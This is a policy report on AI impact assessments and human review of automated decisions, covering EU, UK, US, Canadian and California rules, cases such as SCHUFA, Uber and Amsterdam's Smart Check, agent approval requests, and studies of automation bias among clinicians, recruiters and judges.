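Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a "fundamental rights impact assessment" before the first use of certain high-risk systems. The duty falls mainly on public bodies and on private companies that use AI to score people for credit or insurance. The private employer in the hiring example would generally not have to carry one out, even though its software is high-risk. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the assessment must cover the system's purpose and scope, the people affected, the specific risks, the oversight measures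 and what the deployer will do if the risks materialise.

Article 27 requires a benefits office to describe its human oversight but, unlike the Canadian rules, does not use a score to determine whether an officer must make the final decision. Without a score, an assessment can cover risks that a questionnaire would miss, and offices avoid the odd results of sharp thresholds. But weak assessments are harder to spot, because two offices with similar software could describe different arrangements and both claim to have complied. Like the other duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, Article 27 will apply from December 2027.

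Memoranda from the White House budget office require US federal agencies to carry out an impact assessment for AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, but they do not grade systems into levels. Each agency decides whether a use is covered, and that decision largely determines the requirements because the same minimum practices apply to all covered uses.

Gaikwad and colleagues trace how the practices changed between administrations:

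| Requirement | 2024 memorandum | April 2025 replacement (M-25-21) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the agency used AI | Yes | No |
| Opting out | Yes | No |
| Human review or oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Appeal | Yes | Yes |

Agencies had until April 2026 to put the newer practices in place. The lack of guaranteed notice weakens the right to appeal, as it does in North Carolina. Canada's 2024 proposal, by contrast, would extend notice to the lowest level.

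### Evidence on compliance

An assessment can protect people only if departments complete it. Canadian agencies had published 22 assessments by August 2024, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. One covered software that helps decide veterans' disability benefits, and another covered a system that screens air cargo for possible explosives.

In November 2025 the government published its first register of federal AI systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 organisations, in *Bureaucratic Silences*. The gap between the 22 assessments and the 409 systems does not show that compliance is low, because the figures are 15 months apart, 44% of the registered systems were still in development, and 86% were for internal use. Many tools that transcribe meetings or search documents have no part in decisions about individuals, so the directive does not cover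 them. Calculating the compliance rate would require a count of the systems that need an assessment.

The register is of limited help with that. Das and colleagues list fields for each system's users, status, data sources, developer and expected results, but do not mention one for its impact level. They found that entries rarely explained how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. Many entries described tasks in which errors are likely, such as classifying or summarising documents, without mentioning any risk or limitation. They call the result "visibility without contestability" because the public can see that a system exists but learns little that would help anyone challenge it.

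Das and colleagues studied the register's descriptions, not the systems themselves, so an entry that doesn't mention training doesn't prove that staff lack it. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the register as an early version that officials assembled from existing records, including impact assessments, and says they will replace it after consulting the public. Adding the impact level and a link to the assessment to each entry would make the register more useful.

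The older American evidence is also discouraging. The review that Gaikwad and colleagues cite could verify fewer than 40% of 45 federal requirements, but it predates the 2024 memorandum, so it cannot show how agencies responded to either set of practices. Agencies may also have done some of the unverified work without publishing it, which outsiders would find hard to distinguish from not doing it.

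### When the buyer does the scoring

The main weakness of impact assessments is that the organisation that wants the system usually does the scoring. The first reason for automation listed in the Canadian questionnaire is reducing a backlog. A department with a backlog has an interest in getting a Level II rating, because at Level III its officers would still have to decide every case.

Honest people can score the same system differently. Several questions offer four answers, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", on subjects such as dignity, health and economic interests. An official who thinks a wrongful refusal merely delays a payment might choose "moderate", while a tenant who has faced eviction would choose "very high". Small differences on a dozen such questions can move a system across a threshold.

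The rule for unknown answers makes this worse, because the Government of Canada instructs departments that do not know an answer to select the option with the lowest score. Only some questions offer "unsure" as an answer. Suppose the housing department had earned no deduction but did not know how long the effects of a refusal would last or how reversible they were. If these and other unknown answers took 14 points off its raw score of 98, it would score 84, or just under 50%, and its system would be placed at Level II because the department knew less about it. Giving unknown answers the highest score would instead give departments a reason to find out.

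Canada's principal check is peer review. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers should first check the department's answers against the available evidence. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has addressed them. This is a real safeguard because reviewers check the score itself. The reviewers' report must include a statement validating the impact level, and the department has to publish the report or a summary before launching the system.

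But the department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. The guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest and advises departments to choose outside reviewers, avoid swapping reviews with one another and document any fee. It gives reviewers no veto, so the department can reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons. The official who weighs the report before launch is also responsible for the programme.

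Another weakness is that peer review starts at Level II, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I avoids the experts who could have caught the mistake. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one Employment Insurance system show a score of 30 and a Level I rating, which meant no peer review, no notice and no direct human involvement. Das and colleagues describe the system as identifying claims for which a recalculation would change nothing. This may be harmless, but if officers skip those claims and the software is wrong about one, the claimant could lose money without receiving a refusal to challenge.

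Another Government of Canada assessment covered software that ranks Employment Insurance claims by how likely a recalculation is to change the benefit, with the likeliest first. The software scored only 27 points but was placed at Level II. The two assessments cannot have used the same scale, so only their levels can be compared. Spot checks of Level I systems would be worthwhile, because these two similar tasks ended up with different safeguards.

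Other remedies rely on people outside the project. During a 2022 review of the directive, participants asked the Government of Canada for a public register, stronger oversight and better assessments that were easier to find. The government published the register three years later. The 2024 proposal also required the senior official responsible for a programme to approve the assessment before publication. This tells outsiders whom to hold responsible, but the approval is not independent, because the same official usually wants the programme to succeed.

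Chatham House, a British think tank, found similar problems in companies, whose assessments often lacked external verification and had no clear effect on what the company did. It recommended consulting affected people, publishing the results and giving regulators a supervisory role. It also noted that human rights due diligence requires a company to mitigate the risks it finds, whereas some corporate assessments seem to weigh those risks against the expected benefits. A points system can easily blur this distinction. In the housing example, the department would still have to deal with a fault that wrongly refused disabled tenants, even if the system shortened queues for most applicants.

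### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Even an honest assessment is a forecast, and some faults appear only when a system is used on real cases. Amsterdam learned this with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. In 2025, a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described the city's attempt to make the model fair. Its developers chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect, and left out characteristics such as nationality and gender. When tests showed that an early version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, they adjusted the weight of cases in the training data until the gap had largely disappeared.

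The city's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, opposed the project. It objected to the model's error rates, but it also questioned whether the city should use such a system on welfare applicants at all, which adjusting the training data could not resolve. The council had no power to block the project, and Amsterdam went ahead with a pilot on live applications in 2023.

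The pilot covered about 1,600 applications. The model was biased again, but in a different direction, and was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also selected more people for investigation than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding the applications that needed it. The city had tested the model carefully before the pilot, and the bias had appeared to be controlled in those tests.

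Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check in November 2023. It was able to do so because it had run a limited trial before full use, measured errors separately for different groups, and compared the model with its own caseworkers. Officials also had the authority to stop the project, and they used it after the city had spent heavily. A department that had only completed a questionnaire would have had the reassuring early tests to report, but no pilot results to compare with them.

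## Human review and override: what the law requires

Amsterdam's officials could stop a whole project, but human review usually covers one decision at a time. Several laws now require it for decisions that seriously affect people. These laws differ on when a person must step in, and most don't specify what that person must do.

### The steps of a review

Suppose the hiring software gives an applicant 58 out of 100, two points below the cut-off. Before a recruiter can review the case, it has to reach them. The employer could send them every rejection, only those that applicants complain about, or only those that meet a fixed condition, such as a score within five points of the cut-off.

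The condition for stopping should not depend on the software's own judgement. Strydom (2026), in *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision*, discusses an AI assistant that screens enquiries for law firms. Its vendor promised that it would stop when a matter fell outside its role, but Strydom objects that this works only if the assistant can detect when that happens. It would be better to use triggers the software does not control, such as any mention of a dismissal or a deadline.

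The recruiter then needs the application, the score, the main factors behind it and some idea of where the software tends to go wrong. A recruiter who reads the application first can form a view before seeing the score.

The recruiter must also have options other than agreeing, such as reversing the rejection or asking the applicant for missing information. If a reversal needs a manager's signature and a confirmation does not, recruiters will probably confirm most of the doubtful cases. The record should give reasons for confirmations as well as overrides, because a log of final results alone cannot show whether the recruiter considered the case.

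An override helps only one applicant, so to help others affected by the same fault, someone has to review overrides as a group, as Canada's 2024 proposal required. For example, if recruiters reverse 30 of 50 rejections that involve career breaks, the employer should stop scoring applications with career breaks, correct the fault and reopen earlier rejections.

Organisations can place the human at different points:

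| Arrangement | What the recruiter does | If the recruiter does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Confirms each rejection before it goes out | No rejection goes out |
| Veto during action | Pulls rejections from a queue before midnight | Every rejection goes out |
| Stop control | Switches the software off | The software keeps running |
| Review of samples | Reads some of last month's decisions | Past decisions stand |

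A stop control halts correct decisions along with wrong ones. An employer can usually pause hiring for a week, but an agency that switches off its benefits software needs another way to pay people.

Sampling takes little effort, and Strydom recommends weighting the sample towards rejections. If the law firm's assistant wrongly accepts an enquiry, a lawyer will see it and can correct the mistake, but nobody sees the enquiries it rejects. How often the firm samples also matters. New Zealand law allows 90 days to raise most grievances, and Strydom imagines a caller there whose employer dismissed them 80 days ago. A weekly sample could catch a wrongful refusal in time, while a monthly one might find it after the deadline.

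### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if they are necessary for a contract with the person affected, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

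Human review therefore has two legal roles, as *Humans in the Lead* (2026), the law firm Shoosmiths' report for London's councils, explains. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and organisations must provide it as a safeguard for solely automated decisions.

The first role gives employers a reason to add a recruiter who only clicks "confirm". If this counted as human involvement, the employer would escape Article 22, and rejected applicants would lose their right under it to ask for human intervention later. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidance they endorsed in 2018, which requires the involvement to be more than a token gesture and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

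A similar gap arises when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how its scoring worked but treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since the bank had refused the loan.

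The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. On SCHUFA's reading, the applicant could not have required SCHUFA to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

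The same reasoning could apply to the provider of the hiring software if recruiters reject nearly everyone who scores under 60. But the court set no percentage for "draws strongly", and a high rate of agreement is as ambiguous as a low reversal rate, so someone would have to look at how recruiters handled individual cases.

According to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, Europe's data protection authorities have chosen automated recruitment decisions as the subject of their 2027 joint enforcement action.

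### The Uber fine

The largest penalty involving Article 22 so far concerns Uber drivers. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained on their behalf to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, and it extended the complaint in 2021. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* puts the number of drivers at 171. The case passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

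From 2018 to 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud, for example because they seemed to have taken detours to raise the fare or accepted trips they did not intend to complete. According to the Dutch authority, the software also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently. Blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber.

The authority found that these decisions were automated because of "the complete absence of human intervention", in the words of CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them, and it fined the company €824,990,000. Its decision is dated 17 August 2026 and became public four days later. The same French complaint had already led to Dutch fines of €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024.

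Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never permanently deactivated those accounts without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. It said few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe because of low ratings in 2021.

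The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and leaves out the fraud suspensions, so it does not show how many people lost income. The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, not by counting drivers. The dispute over permanent deactivation is more important, because the two sides disagree about what happened. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports Uber's position slightly differently, as a claim that it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently by software alone. If the courts accept Uber's denial, they will still have to decide whether a temporary loss of income is serious enough to fall under Article 22.

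Uber says its policies now include human reviews and a way for drivers to dispute suspensions, and the European Data Protection Board reports that the violations have stopped. The fine does little to settle how good those reviews must be, because the authority found no human involvement at all. In an earlier case, decided in 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did assess human involvement. It judged that the involvement in Uber's dismissal of drivers for alleged fraud was little more than symbolic.

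### What the AI Act adds

Article 22 regulates decisions, while the AI Act's oversight rules begin with the design of the system. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
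- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

An overseer may have all of these abilities and never use any of them. The item on automation bias is especially weak, since a recruiter can know about the bias and still give in to it.

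The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a railway station with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate checks are important because a second officer who sees that the first has confirmed the match may simply agree. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate, although these are some of the settings in which a false match could do the most harm.

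Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers must tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them.

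The two articles depend on each other. Even a well-trained recruiter has little to review if the provider's software shows a score without the factors behind it, and a clear screen will not help much if the employer gives recruiters 30 seconds per case. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, and neither applies before December 2027.

### Britain and California

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which are now in force. The EU prohibits organisations from making significant decisions by software alone unless an exception applies, while the UK now generally allows it, provided that the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22B keeps tighter limits for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. A British employer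 can therefore let software reject applicants on the basis of ordinary CV data, and has to involve a human only if an applicant asks.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and requires organisations to consider how far they reached the decision by profiling. The definition therefore covers decisions with only a token human reviewer, but *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, by the law firm Kennedys, points out that the Act does not define "meaningful". Under Article 22D, a minister can make regulations on whether a particular arrangement counts as meaningful involvement. Such regulations could give employers certainty, or approve a weak form of review. For now, organisations have draft guidance from the data protection regulator, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026).

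California's rule is narrower but stricter in one respect. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely on one "primarily", a human must corroborate the output. Employers may not use output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

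| | EU GDPR | UK GDPR | California SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Legal or similarly significant effects | Legal or similarly significant effects | Discipline and dismissal of employees |
| Can software decide alone? | Only under an exception | Usually, with safeguards | No |
| When the human acts | Before the decision, or on request under most exceptions | Before the decision, or on request | Before the decision |
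| Can the person sue under it? | Yes | Yes | No |

The California law's weak point is that a reviewer may corroborate an output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because her scanner was idle for 40 minutes. The reviewer can confirm the result by checking the scanner log. An interview might reveal that she was helping an injured colleague, but the law allows witness interviews without requiring them. An earlier version required "an independent investigation", according to a June 2026 analysis by the California Legislature, but the final text does not.

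CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that legislators also removed workers' right to sue, leaving enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The penalty is $500 per violation. They changed "worker" to "employee" and dropped "deactivation" from the main duties, which makes it doubtful that the law would help a driver in the position of the French complainants. In the employee's favour, once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. Proving either will take better records than a list of confirmations.

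### Telling a review from a signature

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in a report published on 14 September 2026 that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wanted the reviewer to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act in the time available. Independence is therefore a fifth test of meaningful involvement, alongside authority, competence, information and time.

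The time a reviewer has for each case is the easiest factor to check. A recruiter who must review 300 rejections in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, without breaks. That may be enough to confirm that an applicant lacks a required licence, but not to judge whether ten years' experience in a different industry is relevant.

Authority is harder to check, because an organisation can grant it only on paper. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) cites a 2018 letter in which Amazon's lawyer wrote that its productivity system generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon replied that supervisors could override it. In just over a year, Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at the warehouse, which employed around 2,500. That figure does not show whether supervisors used their power, which would require knowing how often they overrode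 the system and what happened to those who did.

Independence means independence from both the software and the employer. A recruiter who writes down a provisional judgement before seeing the score is more independent of the software. But the employer discourages disagreement if overrides count against the recruiter's productivity target. The recruiter's competence and information also depend partly on the software provider. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticises developers' ability to pass liability to deployers, who are often in a worse position to identify risks.

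The committee recommended a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee also wanted organisations to disclose and explain their use of systems with significant effects on people. The committee has no power to impose these proposals.

A person can be in the loop and still fail all five tests. Guillaud (2026), in *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, retells an experience of the researcher Antonio Aloisi. An airline put him on a waiting list after its algorithm oversold the flight. Two seats were free, and the staff gave them to the first two people on the list without considering anyone's circumstances. Passengers dealt with staff at the last step, but the staff could only announce the result.

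Human review may even make matters worse. SmarterArticles cites researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A recruiter who signs 300 rejections a day becomes formally responsible for them, although other people chose the software and the cut-off.

Regulators could ask for evidence that a review works. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that both laws neglect the quality of oversight and calls for continuous assessment of whether human control is effective. An employer could add some strong applications with deliberately low scores to the queue and count how many of those scores its recruiters override. Airports check baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into the scans. Even a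 reviewer who passes all five tests may miss errors, and only this kind of measurement would show how many.

### When AI agents ask for approval

The laws above mostly assume there is one output to review. But AI agents, which the Joint Committee describes as software that can make decisions and operate independently to achieve set objectives, may take hundreds of actions in a single task. Many agents ask their user for permission along the way.

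Suppose a recruiter tells an AI agent to shortlist candidates from the 3,000 applications and reject the rest. The agent opens files, searches the web, ranks the applicants, updates a database and writes emails. If it requests approval 400 times and the recruiter spends 15 seconds on each request, the approvals take 100 minutes. Most requests will be trivial, such as permission to open a folder. After 200 harmless requests, the recruiter has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and may approve it without reading it.

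The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often, but then someone has to decide which actions need it. If the agent decides, Strydom's objection applies again, because the supervised system chooses when supervision begins. A written instruction to ask first, like those Gao and colleagues found in software projects, is only slightly better, since it works only if the agent follows it. Withholding the permission itself is safer, because the agent then cannot send email or delete records until the user grants it.

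An agent may also ask for approval too late. If it asks "Send 2,400 emails?", the recruiter can check the wording and the addresses, but the agent already settled who would be rejected when it ranked the applicants without asking. By the reasoning in SCHUFA, the ranking could itself be the automated decision if the recruiter draws strongly on it, and approving the emails would not change that. The recruiter would do better to review the ranking and a sample of the lowest-placed applications before the agent drafts any emails.

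Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful result. An agent might read a note about an applicant's illness, copy a summary into a spreadsheet and later share the spreadsheet with an outside recruitment firm. Each request for approval looks routine by itself. The combination would be easier to see if the user approved a plan at the start. But agents can depart from their plans, so the agent would still need to ask the user again before doing anything irreversible.

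The AI Act could put much of this burden on the employer. A company that turns a general-purpose agent to a high-risk use its provider did not intend, such as ranking job applicants, may legally become the provider. It would then have to design the oversight as well as staff it, including a way to halt the agent in a safe state. A safe halt is harder to achieve for an agent than for a scoring system. If the recruiter presses stop after 1,100 of the 2,400 rejection emails have gone out, 1,100 people have already been rejected.

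## How well human reviewers correct AI errors

Human reviewers can make decisions worse even when they have all the authority, information and time they need. They can overturn a system's right answers as well as correct its mistakes, so review reduces errors only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce.

### The arithmetic of review

Take a yes-or-no decision that has a right answer. The software gets it wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of the wrong outputs and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the right ones. The errors that remain are the mistakes the reviewer missed plus the new ones the reviewer made:

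final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without review the rate would be e, so review helps only when e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f.

Suppose the hiring software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong, so e is 5%. A recruiter corrects 30 of the 50, so d is 60%. If the recruiter also overturns 4% of the 950 correct decisions, that adds 38 new mistakes to the 20 that remain, and the error rate rises to 5.8%. If the recruiter still corrects 30 of the 50 but overturns only 2% of the correct decisions, that adds 19 new mistakes, and the error rate falls to 3.9%.

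Put another way, more than half of the recruiter's overrides have to be right. This gets harder as the software improves, because there are fewer mistakes to find and more right answers to spoil. For a reviewer who catches 60% of mistakes, the limits are:

| Software's error rate | Share of right outputs the reviewer can overturn before review adds errors |
|---|---|
| 20% | 15% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
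| 1% | 0.6% |

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of mistakes when the software is more accurate. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) notes that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, so clinicians become less able to notice when the software fails.

The formula counts every error as equally bad, but errors often differ in how much harm they do. Suppose software decides 1,000 applications for a housing supplement and makes 50 mistakes, all wrongful refusals. An officer corrects 30 of them but wrongly pays 38 people who do not qualify, so the total rises to 58. If a wrongful payment does one unit of harm and a wrongful refusal does five, the officer has still prevented 150 units of harm and caused only 38. The formula also ignores who suffers the errors. A reviewer could reduce the total number of errors while making more mistakes about disabled applicants.

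A rejected applicant may want a named person to answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. However, a software recommendation can weaken the reviewer's sense of responsibility. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One explanation that fits the results is that judges expected less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the decision.

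### Doctors reading scans

Some of the clearest figures come from medicine, because surgery or a panel of specialists can often establish the right answer. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, asked 40 clinicians to look for a torn knee ligament in 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read all the scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI diagnosis and once without, in a randomly assigned order.

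The clinicians were right 87.2% of the time on their own, the AI alone about 91%, and the clinicians with the AI 96.4%. The study's breakdown of the 8,000 assisted readings gives every term in the formula. The AI was wrong in about 9% of readings, and the clinicians reached the right answer in about 67% of those. When the AI was right, they rejected its diagnosis only 0.7% of the time. The resulting error rate is 3.6%.

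In 132 readings, a clinician who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong diagnosis. These errors made up 45.5% of all mistakes in the assisted round, although the AI helped clinicians correct a wrong answer far more often, in 833 readings. The clinicians interviewed afterwards all denied that the AI had misled them, so reviewers' own accounts are poor evidence of how well they review.

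The conditions in this study were favourable. The clinicians could read a scan without help, they saw how reliable each AI diagnosis was likely to be, and the researchers had shown them examples of the AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a less favourable test. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated system, which the radiologists believed was a new AI product.

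The first 10 AI suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment shows how much misplaced trust can reduce accuracy, but not how often it causes harm, because few hospitals would use a product that was wrong in 30% of cases.

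Newer studies have similar findings. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without AI advice. Fluent, confident language might make wrong advice more persuasive, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

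### Recruiters and biased advice

Employers often present human review as protection against discrimination. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested that protection on 528 people in the United States. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates for interview. Four candidates were qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Some rounds included recommendations from a simulated AI with a racial preference.

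Without AI, participants favoured White candidates for well-paid jobs 49% of the time. This rose to 75% with an AI that moderately favoured White candidates and to 90% with one that recommended only White candidates. It fell to 9% when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. Participants who called the recommendations poor still shifted towards them in some conditions.

The qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing someone worse. The experiment therefore shows that biased advice can sway a choice between similar candidates. It is weaker evidence about whether such advice would lead a recruiter to turn down a clearly better applicant.

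For the European Commission's Joint Research Centre study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

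The warning made no measurable difference, and participants followed the generic AI and the fair AI equally often. The generic AI turned a slight preference for women into discrimination against them. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

Yet even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either system. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was aversion to algorithms, and that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. In interviews, participants asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

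In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested whether people defer more to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a human expert. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 citizens, 904 citizens and 1,345 civil servants, and gave participants advice that conflicted with other evidence. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm in any of the experiments. This does not show that they judged the advice well, since they could have trusted both sources equally and too much.

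In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, regardless of its source. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which broke shortly before, had made officials more alert to discrimination.

### Judges who override risk scores

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines what reviewers do over years of real work, which experiments cannot show. It covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override the recommendation for any reason.

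The quality of these overrides is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues used the more or less random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release many people whom stricter judges would detain, so their cases help to estimate the missing outcomes. The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. This separates skill from leniency, because a judge who wants to release more people but ranks their risks as the algorithm does would score the same as the algorithm.

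On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than chance.

The better judges seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

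The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to reliably identify the best ones and let only them override. Judges also had little chance to add anything, because they usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

Reviewers in child welfare may do better. Chouldechova (2022) studied a child maltreatment hotline where a glitch caused a risk tool to show staff some wrong scores. Staff decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after the hotline adopted it, but staff did not follow it blindly. Other research on child welfare suggests that caseworkers' overrides can improve accuracy.

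### What an override rate means

The judges in the bail study overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations overall, 12% when it recommended release and 54% when it recommended detention. Skilled and unskilled judges overrode at similar rates, so a court could not have used the override rate to tell them apart.

A simple example shows why. Two recruiters each review 1,000 decisions, of which the software got 50 wrong:

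| | Recruiter A | Recruiter B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Software's mistakes corrected | 40 | 10 |
| Right decisions overturned | 10 | 40 |
| Errors remaining | 20 | 80 |

Both have an override rate of 5%, but A removes more than half of the errors and B adds 30.

A low override rate is just as ambiguous. If the software makes only five mistakes in 1,000 decisions, a perfect reviewer overrides 0.5% of them, barely more than a reviewer who approves everything without reading it. A high rate may reflect a disagreement about values, as when a judge thinks the algorithm's threshold for detention is too strict. In some workplaces a high rate is a bad sign. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which hiring managers who overrode more often made worse hires.

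To interpret its override rate, an organisation has to know how many overrides were right. Planting applications with deliberately wrong scores measures only d, the share of wrong scores that reviewers correct. An employer should also plant some applications whose scores it knows to be right, to measure f, the share of right scores that reviewers overturn. If a recruiter corrects 24 of 40 wrong scores and overturns 8 of 200 right ones, d is 60% and f is 4%. For software with a 5% error rate, that review adds more errors than it corrects. Because the sample has only 40 wrong scores, the true value of d could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%.

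### Remedies that researchers have tested

*Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* (October 2026) found that reviews of this field mostly recommend remedies without assessing how well they work. The results of existing tests are not very encouraging.

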